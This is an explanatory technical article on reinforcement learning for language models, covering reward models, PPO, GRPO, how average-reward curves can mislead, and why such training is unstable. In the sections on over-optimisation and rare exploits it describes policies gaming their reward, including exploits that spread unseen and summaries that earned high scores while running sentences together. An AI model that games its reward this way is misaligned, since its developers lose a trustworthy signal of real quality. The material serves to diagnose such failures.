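# Average reward as a diagnostic in reinforcement learning on language models, and why such training is volatile and sensitive to feedback labels

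## How a language model is trained on rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Much of the early work was on games and control problems, but since about 2022 it has also been a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The developer then trains it on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Reinforcement learning comes last, with the score used as a proxy for how good an answer is. The people running this stage watch the average reward most closely. This is the mean score of the answers the model produced at the current training step.

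The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) presents OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, as the standard early recipe. InstructGPT's training used roughly 10,000 example answers, then human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

In classic reinforcement learning, a program makes a long series of moves, each of which changes the situation for the next. Episodes are usually shorter for language models. The model receives a prompt from a dataset, writes a response, and receives one score for the whole response, which ends the episode. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training shifts probability towards responses that score well.

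### From preference labels to a score

In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on the judgements of people who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that people cannot supply enough of these judgements before every update. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to imitate them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

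The mathematics comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden strength, and the chance that response a beats response b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two. If strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, for each labelled pair,

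loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response a 1.5 and response b 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers a is 0.73. If the labeller did prefer a, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the labeller marked b, which had a predicted chance of 0.27, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap about 2.7 times as strongly. For a given label, the loss and update are the same whether the labeller chose it for a good reason or by mistake.

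Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so developers set the zero point by convention. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts and shifted their reward models so that the human-written summaries scored zero on average. They trained the reward models on 92,858 comparisons. On held-out pairs, the reward model's ranking matched the labeller's in 63% of cases at 1 billion parameters, 67% at 2.8 billion and 69% at 6.9 billion, compared with 50% expected by chance. The held-out pairs came from a wider mix of models than the training pairs, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in accuracy to this difference.

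### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, was the usual algorithm for training against such a reward model. It involves four networks: the policy, the reward model, a reference model (a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning), and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as Zheng et al. and Huang et al. did.

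Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 Reddit posts, so a full run of a million summaries took just under 2,000 batches. The policy writes a summary of each post by drawing tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so it can write a different summary if the post appears again.

The reward model takes each post with its summary and returns a score at the token that marks the end of the text. A summary without that token gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model learned to score only there and its output at other tokens is not meaningful.

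Next comes a deduction for drift. PPO in this form maximises the KL-penalised reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r(x, y) the reward model's score, and β a coefficient that the developer chooses, 0.05 in Huang and colleagues' runs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it from a sampled response, the training code subtracts each token's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, then adds up the differences. A token whose probability has doubled, say from 0.1 to 0.2, contributes the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With β at 0.05, a summary that scores 4.5 and whose tokens add up to 10 nats has a KL-penalised reward of 4.0. According to Zheng and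 colleagues, the penalty makes the policy less likely to settle too early on one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The advantage measures how much better an outcome was than expected. A reward of 4.0, for example, gives a positive advantage only if the policy usually gets less. The critic predicts the return at each token. In one of Lambert's illustrations, a response earns a reward of 0.73 at its end, while the critic's prediction rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. In the simplest calculation, the advantage is the return minus the prediction, so it is 0.28 at the first token and zero at the last. Subtracting the prediction as a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected direction of the update.

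Most PPO code uses a refinement, generalised advantage estimation. At each token it computes the surprise

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

where r(t) is the reward at that token, V the critic's prediction, and γ a discount on later reward, which language-model training normally sets to 1 (no discount). The advantage is then the sum of this surprise and all later ones, each weighted less than the one before by a factor γλ. With λ at 0 only the immediate surprise counts and everything hangs on the critic's accuracy. With λ at 1 the calculation reduces to return minus prediction, with all its noise. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

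Now the policy changes. The basic rule is to raise the log-probability of each token that the policy produced, in proportion to the advantage, and to lower it where the advantage is negative. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO goes over the same batch several times, four in Huang and colleagues' runs. After the first update the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses, and PPO corrects for the mismatch with a ratio:

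ρ(t) = probability of token t under the current policy / its probability under the policy that wrote it.

The objective to maximise, averaged over tokens, is

min( ρ(t) A(t), clip(ρ(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A(t) ).

A(t) is the advantage, clip forces the ratio into the stated range, and ε sets the width of that range, commonly 0.2. If a token had probability 0.30 when the policy wrote it and its advantage is positive, the update raises its probability until it reaches 0.36. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability until it reaches 0.24. The minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is positive but the probability has fallen to 0.20, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the gradient is not zero and the update can raise the probability again.

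Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but relative to different models. Clipping limits movement away from the policy that generated the current batch, a few updates earlier, so the policy can stay within the clipping range at every step and still end up far from where it started. The KL penalty increases with the policy's total distance from the reference model throughout the run.

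The training code updates the critic on the same batch to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns. It then logs the batch averages, including the mean score before any penalty (the average reward), the mean KL divergence and the mean KL-penalised reward, and starts the next batch.

### GRPO and checkable rewards

The critic is the awkward part of this arrangement. It is a further large network to hold in memory and to train, and Lambert notes that research has not established best practices for building one from a language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, dispenses with it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

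A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so even valid reasoning steps get −0.58 if the final answer is wrong. The method keeps PPO's clipped objective, but any KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

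Dividing by the standard deviation is the disputed step. If four of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.0, but if only one is correct, it gets +2.65. The division therefore gives more weight to problems on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it, since a problem that only one response in the group solved may be the most worth learning from.

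The mathematics example needed no reward model, because a grader can produce the 1 or 0 directly. A grader is a program that compares the final answer with a stored answer key or runs submitted code against tests. Training with such a grader is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on the model Tülu 3, dates the term to that project in late 2024, which used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage. DeepSeek's R1 made the approach famous soon afterwards. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the initial training of the underlying model.

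Developers can choose the algorithm and the reward separately. PPO and GRPO each work with either a grader or a reward model. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists four sources of reward for language models: automatic checks, direct human judgement, a learned reward model, and a second language model acting as judge. Developers also combine these sources. The last stage of R1's training used both checkable problems and reward models trained on general preferences, because some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key.

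### Methods in use in 2026

GRPO and its variants now dominate published work, though the evidence for this is researchers' remarks and model reports rather than a count of training runs. *MM-Doc-R1* (April 2026) still describes PPO as the most widely adopted method and GRPO as gaining ground since R1, while *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (July 2026) calls GRPO "a new mainstream paradigm". The variants mostly change the clipping. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole response instead of one per token, and SAPO replaces the hard clip with a smooth curve; *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) connects both with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping bound and drops the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many adaptations for reasoning tasks also turn the penalty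 off entirely.

According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's account of recent recipes, several developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. The developers of these two models publish their methods, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not release full details, so any description of how they train models in 2026 is partly guesswork.

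### Instability and over-optimisation

Instability is a failure of the optimisation itself, in which updates become erratic or learning stops. In over-optimisation, training succeeds in raising the reward but continues past the point where the true quality of the responses levels off or starts to fall.

Zheng and colleagues describe the typical unstable event as "falling off the cliff", where one oversized update makes performance collapse. PPO's clipping is meant to make such updates rarer, but it offers little protection against over-optimisation, which can happen through small, orderly updates. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs at 1 billion parameters reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats while achieving a higher KL-penalised reward than their other runs of that size. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 85 nats is 4.25 points, and the gain in score exceeded it. But the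 summaries from these two runs ran whole sentences together without spaces, and a GPT model acting as judge preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

Researchers do not always distinguish between the two terms. Zheng and colleagues attribute the instability of plain PPO to over-optimisation, in runs where the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose.

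## What the average reward measures

Written out in full, the average reward at one training step is

average reward = (r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x_N, y_N)) / N.

Here each x is a prompt in the batch, each y is a response that the current policy sampled for it, r is the score from the reward model or grader, and N is the number of responses. The result estimates the average score the policy would get if it answered every training prompt many times. That average depends on the policy, the prompts, the reward function and the sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness in choosing tokens. A change in any of these moves the curve, although people usually watch it to learn only about the policy.

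### Different numbers with the same name

TRL is an open-source training library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Its PPO trainer follows the summarisation work of Huang and colleagues. The documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, lists three averages that people loosely call "the reward". The metric objective/scores is the mean score from the reward model, which is the average reward as defined above. The metric objective/non_score_reward is the mean KL penalty, and objective/rlhf_reward is the KL-penalised reward. The last can fall while the first rises, as in this invented run with a penalty coefficient β of 0.05:

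| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (objective/scores) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| KL divergence (objective/kl) | 20 nats | 50 nats |
| Penalty, β × KL | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| KL-penalised reward (objective/rlhf_reward) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

At this β, the score has to rise by at least 0.05 points for each extra nat of divergence to offset the penalty. Here it rose by one point for 30 extra nats, or 0.033 per nat, so the policy ended up worse on the training objective.

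The sign of objective/non_score_reward is easy to get wrong because sources define it differently. The current documentation defines it as β × KL and subtracts it from the score, so the log for this run would read 1.0 and then 2.5. Hugging Face's *Logging*, the documentation for version 0.4.7, describes the same quantity as the "negated KL penalty", which would be −1.0 and then −2.5. TRL's code at version 0.9.4 also gives each token a reward of −β times its KL. In a 2023 walk-through of OpenAI's original code, Huang and colleagues add β × KL to the score in their worked example, which taken literally would reward the policy for drifting. Readers can check a particular log by adding the logged penalty to the mean score. If the result equals the KL-penalised reward, the logged penalty is negative.

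A KL-penalised curve is also hard to read if β changes during the run. OpenAI's original code raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. According to Huang and colleagues, β started at 0.15 with a target of 6 nats on two of the tasks, and each update multiplied it by

1 + clip(KL / 6 − 1, −0.2, 0.2) × (responses in the batch) / 10,000.

If the divergence stays at 12 nats and each batch has 512 responses, β grows by about 1% per batch and reaches 0.42 after 100 batches. The penalty rises from 1.8 to 5.0 points, so the KL-penalised reward falls by 3.2 points even if the policy does not change.

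Many codebases adjust scores before averaging them. In the setup that Huang and colleagues reproduced, a response without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens got a fixed score of −1, regardless of its reward model score. Suppose 30% of responses fail this test and the rest average 1.0. The overall mean is 0.4, and a policy that learns only to put a full stop in the right place can raise it to 1.0. Some code also clips scores to a fixed range. A response far above the upper limit then counts the same as one just above it, and the average flattens as more responses reach the limit.

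With a grader, the average reward is often a rescaled pass rate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a pass rate of 61% appears as an average reward of 0.22. In one experiment they also penalized long correct answers. The deduction rose from zero at 12,000 tokens to one point at 14,000, so a correct answer of 13,000 tokens earned 0.5. Under such a rule, the average reward can fall because responses have become longer, even if accuracy has not dropped.

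TRL's GRPO trainer can combine several reward functions, for example one for correctness and one for layout. It logs a mean for each, and an overall figure called reward. A 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Logging* defines that overall figure as the mean "after group-wise normalization (advantages)". This cannot be literally right. Normalisation subtracts each group's mean, so the normalised values average zero at every step, yet the same page says to expect reward to increase. The logged number is presumably the mean before normalisation.

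Finally, average rewards may come from different kinds of prompts. TRL's PPO averages come from the responses used for training. According to its documentation, trlX takes training prompts and evaluation prompts as separate inputs. Its reward/mean metric appears to come from the evaluation prompts, since a development note hosted by Weights & Biases links a change in that metric to a change in the number of evaluation samples. This matters because a policy that sees the same prompts repeatedly may do better on them than on new ones. In *Model evaluation*, AWS tells customers never to evaluate on training prompts, where scores overstate performance, and to keep the same evaluation set from one round to the next.

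### The arbitrary zero point

Adding the same number to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged. The number can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Take any function c(x) of the prompt and define a second reward model

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses a and b to prompt x,

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

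r and r′ give the same predicted preference and the same loss, so no number of preference labels can distinguish them. The average reward under r′ is still higher by the mean of c(x) over the prompts in the batch.

Suppose two reward models agree on every comparison between responses to the same prompt. Under the first, the policy averages 1.0 on coding prompts and 1.0 on letter-writing prompts. The second adds 4 points to every coding response and subtracts 2 from every letter. On an even mix of prompts, the same policy averages 1.0 under the first model and 2.0 under the second. If coding prompts then rise to 70% of the batch, the first average stays at 1.0 and the second rises to 3.2. The gap between the averages and the later rise both come from the prompt-dependent offset c(x), so the rise is not evidence that the policy improved.

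The sample log in TRL's documentation shows a score of 3.92 for a summary of a post about unwanted feelings for a friend, and 6.84 for a summary of a post about a noisy mother. The gap of 2.92 does not mean that the second summary is better, because they summarise different posts. If both summarised the same post, the gap would predict a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the second.

Developers set the zero point of the reward by convention, and conventions differ. OpenAI's early code rescaled the reward model so that responses from the reference model had mean 0 and variance 1. Huang and colleagues later set the average score of human-written summaries to zero in their summarisation runs. The code in *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial on the same task, subtracts the score of the human summary of the same post, which removes c(x). A score of 1.0 means one standard deviation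 above the reference model's average response under the first convention, one point above the average human summary under the second, and a predicted 73% chance of beating the human summary of that post under the third.

Even under the third convention, the average reward does not determine the average win rate. If half the summaries score +4 and half score −2, their predicted win rates are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. The mean reward is 1.0, and a single summary with that score would have a predicted win rate of 73%.

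The offset c(x) mostly doesn't affect learning. GRPO subtracts the mean of each prompt's group, so c(x) cancels exactly, and in PPO the critic can learn to predict it. The exception is a reward that mixes in a fixed number, such as a score of −1 for a malformed response. That score discourages malformed responses if ordinary responses score around zero, but encourages them if the reward model's offset puts ordinary responses around −3.

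When a grader scores each response 0 or 1, the average reward can be read directly as a pass rate, so 0.6 means that 60% of responses passed. Pass rates are still comparable only for the same prompts and the same grader.

### How precise the average is

Suppose a step produces 128 responses to 128 different prompts, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, meaning the typical gap between this average and the one an unlimited number of responses would give, is

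1 / √128 = 0.088.

Group-based training rarely has 128 separate prompts in so small a batch. It might use 16 prompts with 8 responses each. Responses to one prompt resemble each other, because some prompts are hard and some get high scores from the reward model whatever the answer. If half the variance lies between prompts and half between responses to the same prompt, the standard error is

√(0.5/16 + 0.5/128) = 0.19.

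This is the precision that about 28 independent responses would give. Sampling more responses per prompt would help very little, because nearly all the error comes from the first term, which depends only on the number of prompts.

The change in average reward from one step to the next is noisier than either average, because it includes the errors of both. With fresh prompts each time, the standard error of the difference is 0.19 × √2, or about 0.27. A run that gains 2 points over 2,000 steps gains 0.001 per step, less than 1/250 of that standard error, so the average will fall on nearly half the steps even in a healthy run. With roughly normal noise, a fall of a full point would happen by chance only about once in 12,000 steps.

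Averaging the reward over many steps reduces noise. The mean of 50 consecutive steps has a standard error of about 0.027, so a difference of 0.1 between one block of 50 steps and the next is probably real. However, a smoothed curve takes many steps to show a sudden change.

Keeping the prompts fixed helps more. If the policy answers the same 16 prompts before and after an update, the variance between prompts largely cancels and the standard error of the difference drops from 0.27 to about 0.09. Similarly, Khatri and colleagues trained on 48 prompts but measured progress on a fixed set of 1,000 others, with 16 responses per prompt in both cases. At a pass rate near 50%, and with the variance again split equally, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points for each training average and about 0.3 points for each average on the fixed set.

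That error comes from sampling responses within a single run, but results also vary between runs. Khatri and colleagues trained their main recipe three times, and the fitted ceiling on the pass rate varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction. They chose to count two methods as equal if they were within 2 points of each other. A very precise average from one run is therefore weak evidence of whether its method would win again in a second run.

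### When the prompt mix changes

The standard error accounts for random variation in the prompts, but not for deliberate changes to them, which do not average out. Khatri and colleagues found that training went better if they permanently dropped prompts from later passes through the data once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 95% and half 35%, for an average of 65%. After the first half is dropped, the training average is 35%, though the policy is exactly as good as before. The policy can then improve for a long time without the average returning to 65%.

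Some training code also discards prompts whose responses all get the same score, since they contribute no gradient. The average reward can differ greatly depending on whether the code computes it before or after this step. If the policy solves 30% of prompts every time, 10% never, and 60% half the time, the average is 0.6 before discarding and 0.5 after. The average after discarding tends to stay near the middle throughout training, because prompts leave the calculation once the policy solves them every time.

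In both cases, the remedy is to measure performance on a fixed held-out set. Khatri and colleagues did this and found that both kinds of filtering led to a higher final pass rate.

### Rare exploits and other things lost in a mean

An exploit is a way of getting a high score without doing the task well. Suppose the policy finds one worth 2 extra points and uses it in 1% of responses. The average reward rises by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. With a standard error of 0.19 per step, distinguishing that increase from noise would take about 700 steps before the change and 700 after, and an ordinary upward trend over those steps would still hide it.

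However, the exploit affects policy updates immediately. In GRPO, if one response in a group of eight uses it and the other seven have equal scores, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer to a hard problem. The size of the bonus makes no difference because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the exploit more common. By the time it appears in 20% of responses, it has added 0.4 to the average reward, and the curve looks like that of a policy that is learning well.

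The average reward also stays the same when opposite changes cancel, as when half the prompts gain 0.5 points and the other half lose 0.5. Very different policies can also have the same 50% pass rate. If a policy solves every problem half the time, nearly every group of responses contains both successes and failures to learn from. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, GRPO has no gradient. TRL reports the reward's standard deviation next to its mean, and the earlier PPO version logged the whole distribution, which both recover some of the information lost in averaging.

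### What the average does establish

The average reward reveals large faults early. If a grader cannot parse the answers, the pass rate is zero from the first step, even on problems that the model could solve before reinforcement learning. If the tests accept every answer, the pass rate is 100%.

If the average reward on a fixed set of prompts stays flat for long enough that the errors are small, the policy is not getting better at earning this reward by more than those errors. The cause may still be unknown, but the flat curve is enough to justify stopping an expensive run.

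A severe breakdown usually shows in the average reward. In several of Khatri and colleagues' runs with a loss function called GSPO, performance suddenly dropped partway through, by far more than sampling error could explain. Going back to a saved earlier version rescued the runs on a model with 8 billion parameters but not those on a larger one. However, a normal-looking reward curve doesn't rule out a breakdown. Zheng and colleagues had a collapse in quality that their reward and loss curves showed no sign of beforehand.

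A rising reward curve shows only that the policy is getting better at earning reward. Huang and colleagues reported that training on summarisation was brittle in their 2023 reproduction, where the reward went up but the sample outputs had clearly overfitted. In the Weights & Biases tutorial, the mean reward rose while ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, ended lower than before reinforcement learning. The tutorial attributes this to ROUGE being a poor measure of what people prefer. That may well be right, and OpenAI's original results had the same pattern, but the reward curve cannot confirm it because the reward is one of the two measurements in dispute.

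### Predicting a run from its reward curve

The best case for taking average reward seriously comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question of whether the early part of a reward curve predicts the rest. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid in the logarithm of the computing used:

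R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours after which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their longest run, the researchers fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and extended it to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the predicted curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual form for predicting pre-training results, did much worse. Its ceiling was 1.0 when fitted to the same data and 0.74 when the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours instead, while the sigmoid's was 0.645 both times. They also fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of shorter runs, and the predictions agreed well with the results at 16,000.

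The test is a little easier than it looks from the headline figure. With the fitted values for the long run (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the policy had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve predicted 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run confirmed a levelling-off that was already well under way. It is still useful to know that nothing unexpected happened in another 50,000 GPU-hours of training, and that an early fit can rank methods. Small batches, for instance, did better than larger ones at first but worse later, so comparing average rewards at an early step would have led to the wrong choice of batch size.

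It is less clear how much the particular shape matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of computing adds the same amount to the reward. Both fitted the observed stretch with an average R² above 0.99, because the sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis around its midpoint. With B at 1.70, it rises from 24% of its total gain at half of C_mid to 50% at C_mid and 76% at twice C_mid. It bends at the next doubling, reaching 91% where a straight line would have passed 100%. Most training runs end before the bend, so a good fit to their data is not enough to locate the ceiling. In the paper's comparison, extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the computing in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning.

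Khatri and colleagues' result also depends on conditions that many runs lack. Their reward was a pass rate with a fixed meaning, and they measured it on a fixed set of problems that the policy had not trained on. The recipes had to be stable. Their initial baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to data from before the breakdown would not have predicted it. The held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems, and in runs with smaller batches, the held-out pass rate kept rising after results on outside benchmarks had stalled.

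TRL's documentation has a simpler rule for PPO. It calls the KL-penalised reward the "ultimate objective" of training and says it "should keep going up" if all is well. The rule is useful for detecting failure, because if β is constant, a sustained fall beyond the noise means the optimiser is failing to increase its objective. But a rising reward is only weak evidence that a run is healthy, since Huang and colleagues' summaries without spaces came from runs that did well by this measure. Even in a good run, the reward won't rise indefinitely if the sigmoid is roughly right. Hugging Face tested its own example run with an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, which preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning.

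The same shape of curve can have several causes, and some of the benign and harmful ones look identical:

| Shape of the average reward | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Flat from the start | Updates too small to matter; all responses to each prompt score the same; a grader that rejects or accepts everything; real gains smaller than the sampling error |
| Rising | Better responses; a spreading exploit; fewer format penalties; easier prompts; memorised training prompts; a closer match to wrong labels |
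| Plateau | The ceiling for this method and data; a policy that has stopped trying new approaches; clipped scores; easy prompts leaving the batch while the policy still improves |
| Sudden jump | A useful new skill; a newly found exploit; a change to the reward function or prompt mix; chance, if the batch is small |
| Crash | An oversized update; more responses cut off at the length limit; a failed grader or test server; harder prompts; a repaired reward function under which an old exploit no longer pays |

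## Why reinforcement learning on language models is volatile

Reinforcement learning on language models has a reputation for being erratic, though repeated runs differ less than that reputation suggests. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) list reward collapse, entropy drift and exploding response lengths among the problems that researchers cite when they propose new techniques. They describe supervised training on a stronger model's answers as stable. People usually give three reasons for the difference: the updates are noisy, the policy generates its own training data, and the training code keeps using responses after the policy has changed. All three effects are real, but none of them necessarily makes a run fail.

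### One score for every token

Supervised fine-tuning on a 500-token example answer gives the model the correct token at each position, while reinforcement learning gives it a single reward for a 500-token answer it wrote itself.

To see what this does to an update, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to some prompt, and r(y) for the score. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

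summed over all possible responses. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises J fastest. The scores don't depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

The second step uses ∇log π = ∇π / π. It turns the gradient into an average over responses drawn from the policy, which the training code can estimate by sampling. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the estimate from one response is

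r(y) × [∇log π(token 1) + ∇log π(token 2) + … + ∇log π(token T)].

The same score multiplies every token's term in the update. For example, a single token, perhaps a minus sign, might decide whether a 1,000-token mathematics answer is right. Right answers score +1, wrong ones −1, and each is equally likely. The other 999 tokens don't affect the result, but the update raises all their probabilities after a right answer and lowers them after a wrong one. These changes cancel over many responses, but in a single response their variances add up, so the noise is about √1,000, or 32, times the size of the one useful term (if all tokens have gradients of similar size). Wrong labels also add errors to the score itself.

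In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that gradient noise is orders of magnitude higher in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. He compares critical batch sizes, beyond which extra examples stop helping much. These are in the thousands for supervised learning, but in the millions of game moves for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. The comparison is loose because a game move is not a response, but it supports his advice that a larger batch is one of the easiest ways to stabilise a run.

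### What a baseline or critic removes

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average score, before multiplying. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(1) = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but it can greatly affect the noise in the gradient estimate if no baseline is subtracted. Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses between two behaviours, picking A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and B otherwise. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for a sample of A and −p for a sample of B. If p is 0.5, A scores 11 and B scores 10, a sample of A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, which correctly makes A more likely. But the standard deviation is 5.25, so it takes about 440 samples to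 bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. With a baseline of 10.5 subtracted from each score, every sample gives exactly 0.25.

A baseline does little to reduce the noise that comes from sampling a response rarely. If p is 0.01 and the baseline is the true average of 10.01, the expected gradient is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is still about ten times that. Nearly all samples are of B and carry almost no information, while the occasional A produces a large update. A baseline also doesn't remove the noise from irrelevant tokens, because it shifts the score for the whole response.

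A critic can do better, since its prediction changes from token to token. If the prediction jumps at the minus sign, that token gets most of the credit. The price is that errors in the critic can get into the gradient. With no discount, and leaving out the KL penalty, generalised advantage estimation for token t in a response of T tokens works out as

A(t) = λ^(T−t) × score + (1 − λ) × [V(t+1) + λV(t+2) + λ²V(t+3) + … ] − V(t),

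where the bracket ends with the term for V(T). If λ is 1, only the score and V(t) remain. The critic makes the prediction V(t) before the policy chooses token t, so it acts as a baseline, and an error in it adds noise but no bias. If λ is below 1, the later predictions count too, and these depend on the chosen token.

With λ at 0.95, the final score has a weight of only 7% in the advantage of the first token of a 53-token summary, and practically zero in a 1,000-token answer. Suppose the critic gives summaries that open with a greeting 0.5 points too much, and this error lasts until the final score arrives 50 tokens later. The token that completes the greeting then gets an advantage that is 0.46 too high, whatever score the summary gets, and the policy learns to write greetings.

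A critic's first predictions are often badly wrong. In the PPO runs of Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output for one summary was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65, the actual score, at the end-of-text token. A critic copied from the reward model starts with the same outputs, so its first prediction is 5.5 points too low. Copying still seems better than starting from random weights. According to Lambert, a critic built from the fine-tuned model with a random output layer makes early training unstable, and many developers train the critic alone for a while before they start updating the policy.

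Improving the critic has helped with long reasoning answers. Khatri and colleagues say that two 2025 methods, VC-PPO and VAPO, train the critic in advance and change how advantage estimation uses λ, and they describe VAPO as very stable and better than GRPO. Training without a critic, as GRPO does, can also be unstable. Their own GRPO run, which followed DeepSeek's recipe, became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more responses hit the length limit.

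### Training on the policy's own responses

Supervised fine-tuning is also noisy. Each batch is a random sample of the data, so it pushes the model slightly off course even when the model already fits the data perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in what happens after that push.

Supervised fine-tuning on two equally good behaviours, with A in half the examples and B in the other half, corrects accidental shifts in p. If an unlucky batch moves p to 0.6, the expected push on θ from the next batch is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, which moves p back towards 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the examples, so A now appears in 60% of them. If every response gets a reward of 1, with no baseline, the expected push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The accidental shift therefore persists, and later ones add to it.

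When the rewards are equal, the policy samples the more common behaviour more often, but each sample moves θ less. The two effects cancel on average, so it is only half right to describe this as a loop in which more sampling leads to more reinforcement. With a reward gap Δ in A's favour, the expected push on θ is Δ × p(1 − p). This push grows as A becomes more common, up to p = 0.5, and always favours A. If the gap comes from a flaw in the reward model, the policy's own samples provide no counterexamples to correct it.

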